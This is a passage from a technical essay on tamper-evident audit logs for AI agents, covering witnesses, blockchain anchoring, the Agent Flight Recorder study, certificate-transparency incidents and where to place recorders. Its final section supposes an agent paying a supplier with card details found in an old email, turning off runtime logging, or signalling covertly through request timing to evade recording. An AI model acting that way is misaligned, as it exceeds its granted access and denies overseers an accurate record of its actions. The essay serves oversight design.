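The draft also states that rewriting the registry would go unnoticed only if every witness colluded. Under the formula, however, a split view can go unnoticed without any collusion, because a reader's software reports a log as "witnessed" based on one chosen witness. If the manager relies on one witness and the auditor on another, the registry can show each witness a different log, even if both witnesses are honest. Someone must still compare what the witnesses published, as the draft acknowledges. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording individual AI decisions, also warns that an independent witness may be dishonest and sign conflicting histories, and that exposing this requires comparing records across several observers.

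Public witness services are still young. In the spring of 2026, transparency.dev listed a staging witness from TrustFabric, with the production version still in preparation. A little later, IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page showed a second operator at a similar stage, with test and staging witnesses that already offer post-quantum signatures alongside the older kind. Sigstore, which runs a widely used log for signed software, announced in *Rekor v2 GA* that it would build witnessing into the new version of its log, but has since decided to keep the old version as the default for the foreseeable future. A company that wants witnesses for its agents' logs today will probably have to recruit some of them itself.

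### Timestamping authorities and trusted hardware

A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time. *Permissionless Blockchains and Secure Logging* (2019) describes this as a way to prove that data existed before a given moment. The reader has to trust the authority's clock and key.

A timestamp alone does little against split views. The operator can have both eight-entry roots timestamped on the same afternoon and give one receipt to the manager and the other to the auditor, and both receipts will be valid. The timestamping authority signs whatever it receives and has no reason to notice that two hashes are meant to represent the same log. It would help only if it also published, in order, every hash it had signed for the operator, which would make it a kind of log or witness.

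Another option is a managed ledger that runs in trusted hardware. The ledger program runs in a part of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor signs a statement identifying the exact program that is running, and readers compare this with the published code. If the program is written to sign only one history, the operator cannot make it sign a second. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this design, in combination with consensus protocols, but say little about it. Readers now have to trust the chip maker and the program instead of the operator, and a stolen hardware key or a leak from the protected area would break the guarantee. An operator may also be able to restart the ledger from an old saved state and extend it differently. Running several copies that must agree on each new entry makes this harder, provided one company does not control them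 all.

### Anchoring in a public blockchain

Anchoring means placing a checkpoint with an outside service that the log's operator cannot alter. For example, the timestamping company Surety published its checkpoints in a newspaper. A public blockchain records a checkpoint within minutes.

Posting a hash to a blockchain does not by itself prevent a split view, because the operator could post two roots and point different readers to each. Tomescu and Devadas address this by using Bitcoin's rule against double spending. Each Bitcoin payment spends the output of an earlier payment, and the network rejects any attempt to spend the same output twice. Their log writes each checkpoint into a payment that spends the output of the previous checkpoint's payment. An operator who wanted two different eighth checkpoints would have to spend the seventh one's output twice, so splitting the log is as hard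 as splitting Bitcoin's own transaction history. A reader needs to know only the log's first transaction to trace the later checkpoints.

The design also let readers avoid downloading the whole blockchain, then about 90 GB. They needed only about 35 MB of block headers plus about 600 bytes for each checkpoint. Publishing a checkpoint cost 7 to 12 US cents in fees at the time. Checkpoints could be published at most once every ten minutes, and readers had to wait at least an hour before relying on one.

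### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and in Vienna, applies anchoring to AI agents and measures what each layer contributes. It assumes an intruder takes over the agent's machine and then tries to edit, delete or reorder the history recorded before the takeover, or to fork it into two versions that share a beginning.

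For each action, the recorder writes an event with eight fields: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved, what actually ran, what changed, which documents and tool outputs fed into the decision, which versions of the code were loaded, and which other agent had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It stores the full content separately, encrypted if the operator wishes, and adds only a short record with the content's hash to the log.

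Each event record includes the hash of the one before. After every 100 events, the recorder closes the batch, called an epoch, and builds a Merkle tree over it. It then hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous epoch:

```
R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))
```

Here M(t) is the Merkle root of epoch t. Removing a whole epoch breaks the link to the next one. The recorder sends only R(t) and a pointer to its predecessor to the blockchain, where a program of about 30 lines, called a smart contract, stores them.

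The experiment compared five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one. The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end.

| Configuration | What it adds | Edits found | Deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found | Median time per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Plain text log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs |
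| Schema | The eight fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs |
| Chain | Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs |
| Merkle | A tree for every 100 events | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs |
| Full | Anchoring on a blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed one position in ten, the final event, because no later hash depends on it. Its 90% detection rate therefore reflects the choice of positions, and testing every position in the log would have given a rate very close to 100%. The Merkle layer detected the change to the final event because the closed epoch already held a hash for it.

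These rates apply to a rather careless intruder. The chain exposed edits in the middle of the log only because the simulated intruder did not recompute the later hashes. An intruder who can rewrite the tree could also hide edits there by recomputing its hashes. The paper says that its rates depend on what evidence the verifier holds, and that detecting the removal of events from the end of the log after a break-in requires copies on another machine. The 10,000 events also fill exactly 100 epochs, so the test included no events still waiting for their epoch to close.

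Anchoring was the only layer that exposed forks. To test it, the researchers recorded and anchored one history, recorded a second that branched off from it, and compared the second with the anchored roots. The roots differed in all ten cases, as they must if the hash function works. Comparing the second history with a root held by a witness would also have revealed the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test any alternative to a blockchain, such as signed digests or a timestamping authority. Their result supports keeping the root externally but does not establish whether it should be kept on a blockchain.

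The main workloads were synthetic, produced by a generator that imitated an agent's tool calls. The researchers also replayed five real runs by a coding agent to check the speed, but these contained only 38 events in total. Speed is not a concern anyway, since the full system takes under 50 microseconds for a typical event. About one event in a hundred takes up to 30 milliseconds because it closes an epoch and signs the transaction. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

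The eight fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated investigation, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a lookup in the structured log returned only that one. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so a real investigator should expect a smaller advantage. Even without any cryptography, the fields would still be useful to anyone who has to find entry 7 among 100,000 others.

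### What it costs to leave less exposed

With one event a second and 100 events in an epoch, up to about 100 seconds of history are still waiting for an anchor and therefore exposed to an intruder. Smaller epochs shorten the exposure but require more transactions. For 100,000 events, or about 28 hours of work at that pace, the paper gives these figures:

| Events per epoch | Exposed history | Transactions | Cost on Ethereum's main chain | Cost on a second-layer chain |
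|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

A second-layer chain processes transactions cheaply and periodically posts the results to Ethereum. The researchers measured the computation for each transaction on a test network, at about 91,800 units of "gas", and estimated the cost from assumed prices. At $2,500 per ether and 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas, a transaction on the main chain would cost $6.89. On the second layer, at 0.01 gwei per unit, it would cost about a quarter of a cent. Costs are proportional to these assumed prices, so if main-chain gas cost 3 gwei per unit, 1,000 transactions would cost $689 instead of $6,885.

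The price depends on how often the operator anchors and hardly at all on how much each root covers. A company with a thousand agents can put all of them into one tree and anchor it every 100 seconds for the same $2.30. The purchasing agent's whole run has only eight entries, so if nothing else uses that log, the epoch will never fill and the payment entry will stay open to rewriting. An operator should close an epoch after a fixed number of events or a fixed time, whichever comes first.

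Exposure can also grow unintentionally, because the agent keeps acting when the blockchain is unavailable and its actions wait to be anchored. But an operator with something to hide can deliberately anchor late, and according to the paper, someone has to watch for this.

### How immutable is a blockchain?

In Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions, about every ten minutes. Sometimes two miners succeed at nearly the same moment and the chain splits into two branches. The network follows whichever branch gathers more computing work and drops the other, along with any transactions found only there. This is called a reorganisation. Tomescu and Devadas report that accidental ones are infrequent and discard at most one or two blocks. An anchor in a dropped block usually reappears in a later one, but may not if the operator has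 meanwhile sent a conflicting transaction.

A transaction has finality once reversing it is no longer practical. In Bitcoin, reversal becomes harder with each new block, and the custom of waiting for six blocks explains Catena's one-hour delay. Since 2022, Ethereum has used a voting system in which participants pledge money. A block normally becomes final within about 15 minutes, and reversing it after that would cost the attackers at least a third of all the money pledged. On a second-layer chain, a single company often runs the server that orders transactions, and its instant confirmation is only a promise until the batch containing the transaction reaches Ethereum and becomes final there. For anyone worried that the chain operator is dishonest, this delay adds to the 100 seconds.

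People can also agree to change the outcome. In 2016 thousands of investors put ether worth about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. In June an attacker used a flaw in the contract to take about a third of the ether. Ethereum's developers proposed a special rule that would move the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it, and in July most of the network adopted the rule. A minority refused and continued the original chain under the name Ethereum Classic.

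The DAO fork is often cited as proof that blockchains are not immutable, and it does prove this for account balances. It is weaker evidence about anchored hashes, because the fork left the old blocks in place, including the attacker's transactions, and overrode only their effect on who owned what. A checkpoint anchored before the fork is still on both chains, but one anchored afterwards may be on only one of them, so a reader would need to know which chain the operator meant.

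The three attacks on Ethereum Classic in August 2020 are a more direct warning. Each time, attackers gathered more computing power than all the honest miners combined, privately built a longer branch and then released it, so the network dropped the blocks it had been following. The first attack replaced more than 3,000 blocks and the third more than 7,000, which is roughly a day of history at about 13 seconds a block. The attackers wanted to spend the same coins twice, but an operator could use the same technique to replace an anchored root. Ethereum Classic was vulnerable because it was small and attackers could rent enough suitable hardware to overpower its miners. Nobody has managed anything comparable on Bitcoin or Ethereum's main chain.

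The practical advice is to use a large chain, wait for finality, and keep a copy of each anchored root along with the block that contained it. A reader with that copy will at least notice if the chain later shows a different root.

### What a blockchain adds to witnesses

Witnesses work only if readers have agreed on a list of them beforehand. With a public blockchain, two parties that never agreed on an intermediary can both look up the same root, and so can a court that neither of them chose. The root also remains available if the operator goes bankrupt. *Agent Flight Recorder* considers this the blockchain's one real advantage and finds it in none of the other four options it compares.

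The claim holds only if readers know which smart contract and which sender belong to the operator, a condition the paper addresses elsewhere. Under the paper's scheme, the operator announces both separately, for example in a signed document, and the earliest root for each epoch counts as the valid one. An operator who gives the manager one address and the auditor another has created a split view again, this time through the addresses. The parties therefore need to agree on which contract and sender to check before a dispute begins, though they don't need to agree on whom to trust.

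Anchoring does not preserve the entries either, and the 32 bytes on the chain are useless if the company loses the entries or deletes them on purpose. No kind of publication helps with an action that never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof of this. Leaving out a forbidden action changes neither the entries that the operator signs nor the checkpoint over them, so all the checks still pass.

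### Choosing where to publish

| Method | Whom or what readers trust | What they must agree on first |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing checkpoints | Each other | A channel the operator does not control |
| Witnesses | That fewer than 2k − n of them are dishonest | The list of witnesses and the quorum |
| Timestamping authority | Its clock and key, for dates only | The authority |
| Ledger in trusted hardware | The chip maker and the published program | The ledger service |
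| Public blockchain | That no attacker can outweigh its participants | The chain and the operator's address on it |

A company that only wants to check its own agents does not need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash chain on write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits. The company should also send each checkpoint to a department that does not run the agents, such as internal audit, and have the manager's software compare its own checkpoint with that copy. This would catch the two versions of entry 7 at almost no cost.

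If the company and its supplier both trust the same accounting firm, they should have it countersign every checkpoint or keep the log. Another IETF draft, from April 2026, takes the second approach. The agent's operator issues signed records and gives them to an independent custodian, whose checks before accepting a record include the hash chain, the order of times and gaps in the sequence. A timestamping authority is easy to add if the parties may later argue about dates. The custodian can still be dishonest, so each side should keep the checkpoints it receives and occasionally compare them with the other's.

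Public anchoring is worth the few dollars it costs when the parties are strangers, such as two agents that meet on an open market and trade once. A well-known public witness network would work as well if both sides already accepted it, but few networks have enough independent operators yet. The purchase order should name the chain and the contract address so that neither side can substitute a different one later. Each side should also save its own copy of the entries and their inclusion proofs at the time of the trade, and wait for finality before releasing any payment it could not afford to lose.

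## What certificate transparency has caught and missed

Certificate transparency is the largest and longest-running test of a public append-only log. Since 2013, its logs have recorded the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs are Merkle trees with signed checkpoints, like those described above, so their successes and failures are the best available evidence of how such records work in practice.

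### Certificates and the DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank. The server presents a certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a public key. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust to check that an applicant controls the name. Most of the hundreds of CAs can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless or compromised CA can put every site at risk.

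According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the investigation, an intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), on 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the part that held the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate covering Google's subdomains. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, until somebody posted it publicly on 28 August.

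After an intruder broke in, DigiNotar could not work out which certificates it had issued. It generally kept its logs on the compromised servers, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not call the list complete, because the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. Some servers also held serial numbers that matched no official record. As De Tomas Colatin recounts in *DigiNotar (2011)*, software makers therefore had to stop trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, good and bad, and the company went bankrupt. AI agents that can write to their own logs have the same weakness.

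### How logging works, and why browsers insist on it

Engineers at Google responded by proposing that CAs publish every certificate they issue. The process now has six steps:

1. The CA prepares a precertificate, which has the same content as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the entry within a set time, typically 24 hours.
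4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the website.
5. A visitor's browser checks that the certificate carries enough SCTs from logs it recognises, usually two or three, and otherwise refuses it.
6. Monitors download the new entries and alert website owners to certificates for their names.

The browser's refusal in step 5 deals with certificates left out of the logs, which hashes alone cannot detect. A dishonest CA can still omit a certificate, but the major browsers will then reject it, so it can't be used to impersonate a site to their users. For the certificate to work, the CA has to log it where the site's owner can find it. An attacker may still log a rogue certificate and hope to finish the attack before anyone reads the entry.

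However, the browser checks only the promise. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, found no major browser that asks a log for an inclusion proof. Such a request would tell the log's operator which sites a person visits and would slow browsing. A log operator who colludes with a CA could therefore sign an SCT and never add the certificate to the log.

Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol, to test whether the available evidence always identifies the guilty parties and never blames an innocent one. The basic system passes only if the log is honest. Chrome adds SCT auditing, in which users who opt in send Google some of the SCTs they receive, and Google looks for the promised entries. In the analysis, this removes the need to trust the log, but having readers compare checkpoints does not. One reason is that a certificate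 the log never added is missing from everyone's copy, so the copies agree.

### Scale and rules in 2026

CAs issue tens of millions of certificates a day. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), citing data from the internet company Cloudflare, puts the number logged in the first quarter of 2026 at 10.94 billion, or about 120 million a day. That total probably counts many certificates more than once, since each goes to several logs.

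Only a few organisations run the logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists eight, including Google, Cloudflare and the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt. Chrome requires each log to be available 99% of the time, and its monitoring software checks that the log adds certificates on time and keeps its tree consistent. Security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours. Chrome retires the log in serious cases.

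Until this year, a CA could issue a public certificate without logging it. Browsers would reject the certificate, but other software might accept it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) closed most of this gap. Since 15 June, every CA that Chrome trusts has had to put each website precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate. A CA that breaks the rule risks losing Chrome's trust altogether, so CAs now have a reason to log even certificates that no browser will see.

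The rule reduces privacy. DigiCert (2026), a large CA, says some customers used to keep certificates out of the logs because the names in them revealed unannounced brands or details of internal networks. It withdrew that option on 1 June and advised those customers to use private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default. DigiCert's notice says final certificates must be logged too, but Chrome's policy only recommends this.

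Enforcement is weaker outside browsers. Some mobile apps check SCTs against a copy of Chrome's list of logs, although Google forbids this, and Google's updates to the list have broken several of these apps. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*, the company is freezing the copies these apps use and adding two imitation logs, whose private keys anyone can download. An app that cannot update in time will keep working, because its developer can use those keys to produce the required SCTs. An attacker can do the same, and the app will accept a certificate that no real log contains. Anyone who demands proof of logging also has to keep the list of acceptable logs up to date.

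### The catch that cost Symantec its certificate business

Chrome began requiring SCTs in January 2015, at first only for extended validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the applicant's legal identity. On 14 September that year Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an extended validation precertificate for google.com without Google's permission. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported four days later that Google had found it in the logs. The precertificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think users had been at risk.

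Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google's staff then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported on 12 October another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

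In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, founder of the certificate company SSLMate, searched the logs and found more certificates that Symantec had wrongly issued. SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates* reports that some were for example.com, whose owner confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorised them. Ayer counted 108 bad certificates in all, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*.

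The investigation that followed damaged Symantec more than the certificates themselves did. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known of their security deficiencies. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* says that Chrome then withdrew its trust over three releases, starting with newly issued certificates, until Chrome 70 (October 2018) rejected all the rest.

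The logs did not catch all of this. In 2015 most of Symantec's certificates did not have to be logged, and the company found the 2,458 through its own second audit. But it did that audit only after outsiders had used a record it could not edit to show that its first count was wrong. The penalty came from Chrome, which could make Symantec's certificates worthless to customers, and took full effect three years after the first discovery. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, points out that certificate transparency depends on mechanisms outside the log, such as revocation, to deal with a bad certificate.

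### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare did not notice

Cloudflare runs a free service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numeric addresses of websites for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for that address without permission. All 12 were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs and a monitor that warns its customers about unauthorised certificates, but it learned of these 12 only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

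Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company missed the certificates. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, staff could not have reviewed every alert by hand, because the company has so many names and certificates and had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, the company had not switched them on for all its own domains.

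Someone outside Cloudflare posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Two people then used Cloudflare's channel for reporting security problems, but its staff misjudged both reports. A message to a public mailing list on 3 September reached the right team, which declared an incident about an hour later. By the next morning Fina had revoked all twelve certificates. It had revoked nine of them before the story became public, five within 33 minutes of issue, so somebody at Fina had evidently noticed some of the mistakes without telling Cloudflare.

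Fina said the certificates came from internal testing and that staff had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, but it could not verify Fina's statement that the private keys had never left Fina's systems. The danger was limited because Chrome, Firefox, Apple devices and Android did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's software did.

Discovery also depended on luck. Most programs that look up internet addresses do not ask for SCTs, so a certificate for 1.1.1.1 would have worked with them whether or not it was in a log. Fina logged its certificates anyway. Even Chrome's 2026 rule, which applies only to CAs that Chrome trusts, would not have required it to.

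In a more serious case in 2023, the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, discovered that somebody had been intercepting encrypted traffic using valid certificates they had never requested. They noticed only because the interceptor let one of the certificates expire, although the logs had contained the evidence for months. A contributor to a certificate transparency mailing list remarked that the system would not have alerted users, because the certificates were correctly logged. Only the operators could have recognised the certificates as false, and they were not monitoring the logs.

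### When the log itself fails

The Yeti 2022 log failed because a single bit flipped. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor, Cert Spotter, downloaded the log's certificates, recomputed the root and found it did not match the checkpoint. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) traces the fault to entry 65,562,066. After the log's operator said that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the checkpoint, Ayer tried flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn, and one of the resulting hashes produced the published root. The likely cause was faulty hardware or a cosmic ray.

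The operator could not repair the damage. Making the entry match the checkpoint would have required finding different data that produced the wrong hash, which is infeasible. The alternative was to sign a second root for the same log size, which is exactly what an operator presenting a split view does. Because the proofs do not show whether the cause was an accident or an attack, the log stopped accepting entries and browsers moved to retire it.

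The Yeti failure didn't affect web users, because each certificate carries SCTs from at least two logs. Under Chrome's and Apple's rules at the time, one SCT had to come from a log that was still approved, while the others only had to come from logs that were approved when they signed. A certificate with one SCT from Yeti and one from a still-approved log kept working. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected users either.

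The second failure happened at Cloudflare. On 30 July 2025 its new log raio2025h2a lost some of the files that store its tree. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, traced this to a recent software change. If the log failed to save its data and then failed to reload its last good state, it kept running despite the missing data. Cloudflare's monitor encountered the gap 47 minutes later and recorded an error but did not send an alert. The Chrome team told Cloudflare about the problem the next day and credited Ayer with the discovery. No browser had accepted the log yet, so no user depended on it. Cloudflare withdrew it, fixed the bug and started a replacement.

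Three weeks later Ayer found another fault in Cloudflare's logs. Some entries lacked the last link in the chain of certificates that connects a website's certificate to a trusted CA. This time Valenta could offer a repair, because the Merkle tree does not cover that part of an entry. The Chrome team agreed, and by 2 September Cloudflare had rewritten the affected entries in all of these logs, which then showed no sign of the fault. Everyone involved acted openly and for good reasons, but an operator had edited old entries in an append-only log, and no inclusion or consistency proof would have revealed it. A company building a log for agents should check which fields the hash covers, because anyone who can write to the storage can change the rest.

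Ayer's name comes up in the Symantec case, the Yeti failure and both of Cloudflare's faults. Anyone can read these logs, but few people seem to read them closely.

### How much the monitors miss

Most website owners cannot read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) calculated in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that even the smallest useful set of logs grew by about 28 GB a day in 2018. Owners instead rely on monitoring services that download everything and let people search by name.

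Li and colleagues tested five such services in October 2018 by searching for the certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody had a complete list, so they compared each service with the pooled results of all five, a total of 382,051 certificates. Every service missed some, and each may have missed a larger share than measured, because a certificate that all five missed would not be in the pool. Sun, Lin and colleagues searched daily for the certificates of about 4,000 websites over 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 (*Certificate Transparency Revisited*, 2024).

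| Service | Missed in October 2018 | Missed on at least one day in 2020 | Missed throughout the 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

The last column matters most to an owner who checks regularly, and some services do much better on it than others. Many of the certificates missing in 2020 were only late. SSLMate and Google showed nearly all of their delayed certificates within two days, while Entrust took up to 51 days. Most of SSLMate's misses came from searches that returned an error message, so a user would at least have known something had gone wrong. Small sites also fared better than large ones. In the 2018 test, all five services found the certificate of every popular site that had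 only one.

Some of the gaps had simple causes that an attacker could exploit. Entrust returned at most 5,000 results per search, and Facebook lost certificates when its results ran past one page. Entrust's search was also case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could have obtained a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers would accept for Facebook's site but a search for the usual spelling would miss.

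These measurements are old, and the services have changed since. Google's closed before the 2024 paper appeared. But the weakness remains, because a certificate log can prove that an entry is present but not that a search returned every relevant entry. Crosby and Wallach's searchable tree can prove both, so a company whose auditors will search its agents' log should consider building one in from the start.

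### Three relatives

Go, a programming language developed at Google, has used a public log of software hashes, called the checksum database, since 2019. When a developer's computer first downloads a version of a package, the Go tool compares the package's hash with the one in the log and refuses the package if they differ. Unlike browsers, the tool also verifies the log's proofs itself. These checks regularly reveal that maintainers have changed a version after publishing it, usually for innocent reasons.

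The log ensures that everyone gets the same code, but it does not protect them if that code was malicious from the start. In 2021 somebody published a Go package containing a backdoor, under a name close to that of the database BoltDB, and later replaced the code in the public repository with a clean version. Google's download service kept serving the stored original until the security company Socket reported it in 2025.

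Sigstore's log, Rekor, records who signed a piece of software and when. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision package. Rekor's records showed investigators that the first two had come from the project's own automated build system, which the attackers had subverted. Two later versions had no such records, because the attackers had uploaded them directly with a stolen access token. But it was users who raised the alarm, and the standard Python installer accepted all four versions, with or without records.

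Key transparency protects encrypted messaging. To send a message, a phone first asks the service for the recipient's public key, and a dishonest service could supply its own key and read the message. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage now keep their users' keys in append-only directories, so a user's phone can check which keys the service lists for that user. The directories hide their other entries, which makes key transparency the closest of the three to what a private log for agents would need. It is not publicly known to have caught any tampering. That could mean the check deters tampering, nobody has tried, or too few people use it.

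### What carries over to agents

A payment is the agent action most like a certificate, because it has no effect unless somebody accepts it. The payment service could refuse any order from the purchasing agent that arrived without proof of logging. The agent could then no longer send $5,800 and leave entry 7 out of the record. The service should require an inclusion proof against a witnessed checkpoint, because if it accepted a promise to log the order within 24 hours, the money could leave before the order was logged. It should also accept proofs from more than one log, so that a flipped bit in one of them doesn't stop the company's purchasing.

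Certificate authorities accepted logging because Chrome could cut them off from a large share of the world's internet users. Someone with enough market power would also have to insist on logging for AI agents. A card network or a major cloud provider could impose a similar condition, but a small supplier who asked for it would probably lose the sale.

An agent's log would also be harder to check than a certificate log. Certificates all have much the same format, and a domain's owner can usually judge one by asking whether anyone there requested it, though Cloudflare failed to do even that. To judge the $5,800 payment, a reader needs the price limit in entry 1, the supplier's quote and the manager's approval. Another agent's log may instead contain medical records or edits to software. Most of these logs will also be private, so an outsider like Ayer won't come across a problem by chance.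 The company, or a customer with access, has to assign someone to check them.

The biggest difference is that most agent actions have no recipient who would demand proof. A file opens and a database deletes a table whether or not a log has an entry for it. CAs have the same problem with their internal audit logs, which browsers never check. In 2026 djeffery reported on Mozilla's public bug tracker that Certainly, a CA, had lost some or all of the expected audit entries for 5,868 certificates. All but one came from a load test on 1 and 2 April, in which the system issued about 300 certificates a second and overwhelmed the logging software. The certificates were still issued normally, and Certainly found the gap only during its annual audit, by which time they had all expired. For an agent's file edits and database commands, the company has to enforce logging itself, with a gateway that holds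 each action until the log has recorded it.

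## Placing the recorder so that actions cannot bypass it

A gateway can hold only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the purchasing agent finds the company's card details in an old email and uses them to pay the supplier a second $5,800 on the supplier's website. The program that writes the log receives no record of this payment, so the log still has eight entries. The chain from C1 to C8 is intact, the inclusion proof for entry 7 is valid, and every witness countersigns the root. These checks correctly pass because they cover only the eight actions in the log.

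An omission is an action that took place but was never recorded. Hashing cannot reveal omissions, so *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim completeness.

Few agent actions have a recipient who could refuse them for not being logged, the way browsers refuse unlogged certificates. For other actions, whether the record is complete depends on where the company puts the recorder, the component that writes the entries, and whether the agent can act without going through it.

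### Five places for a recorder

In the simplest arrangement, the agent reports its own actions. Zhang's log for agents on personal computers records commands this way. The agent runs a command itself, then submits a description of it with hashes of the input and output. The trusted program that keeps the log checks the description's format but not whether the hashes refer to anything real.

Zhang argues that the system is complete, meaning that it logs every action that passes the permission check and fits the agent's budget. In a test with 20 submitted actions, the system logged the 15 that were permitted and kept no record of the five that were not, which Zhang defends as a deliberate trade-off. But completeness covers only the actions an agent submits, so a system can meet this definition even if an agent runs a command without submitting it and the log never records it. A buyer who reads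 "complete" in a product description should ask what the product counts as an action.

The runtime is a better place for the recorder, since it executes the tool calls and can record them without the agent's cooperation. However, it can miss what happens inside a tool. If the agent writes a script that sends 40 emails and has the runtime run it, the runtime records one command. If the script downloads a second script, the log may not contain the code that ran. Many agents also share the runtime's permissions and can switch off the runtime's logging.

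A gateway is a separate program, preferably on another machine, that sits between the agent and the services it uses. It records requests in terms an auditor understands, such as a payment of $5,800 to a named supplier. It must be the agent's only route to those services. The card details in the old email gave the purchasing agent another route, and a forgotten password in a configuration file would too. The company therefore has to keep working credentials only in the gateway and block every other network route.

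*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) does both. It gives the agent fake credentials, and a supervisor outside the agent's reach swaps in the real ones when it forwards an approved request. The fake credentials don't work in requests that bypass the supervisor. The card number in the email is genuine, however, so the network policy would still have to keep the agent off the supplier's payment page.

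The operating system can record every program that starts, every file it opens and every connection it makes, including those of the script with the 40 emails. An agent would need administrator rights or a flaw in the system to get around this. But an auditor can learn little from the entries about what the agent was doing. Zhang objects that such tools record system calls, the small requests that programs make to the operating system, and cannot connect them to an agent's actions. For a payment, the auditor would see that a few kilobytes of encrypted data went to a payment company and when, but not how much money moved.

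Trusted hardware makes the recorder even harder to reach. Airlock, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two virtual machines that the processor isolates from each other and from their host computer. The agent runs in one, and the other holds the supervisor, the credentials and the log. The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own. It has only one channel for network traffic and one for files, both leading to the supervisor's machine. Even if the agent takes over its whole operating system, it has no ordinary route out that bypasses the recorder.

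| Where the recorder sits | What it captures | How an action could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent submits | The agent leaves it out, on purpose or by mistake |
| The runtime | Each tool call and its result | It happens inside a tool, or the agent's code alters the runtime |
| A gateway | Each request to the services behind it, with names and sums | The agent finds another route or another credential |
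| The operating system | Programs, files and connections | The agent gets administrator rights or exploits a flaw |
| Separate trusted hardware | Traffic to the network and the disk | The processor, its firmware or the supervisor has a flaw |

Abdollahi and colleagues add that their design does not remove every covert channel. For example, an agent colluding with the host computer could signal to it through the timing of its requests.

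The recorders lowest in the table are the hardest to avoid, but a gateway's entries are much easier to read. The company can use both and compare their records. If the operating system's log shows a connection to a payment page at 14:02 and the gateway has no entry for that minute, somebody should find out why.

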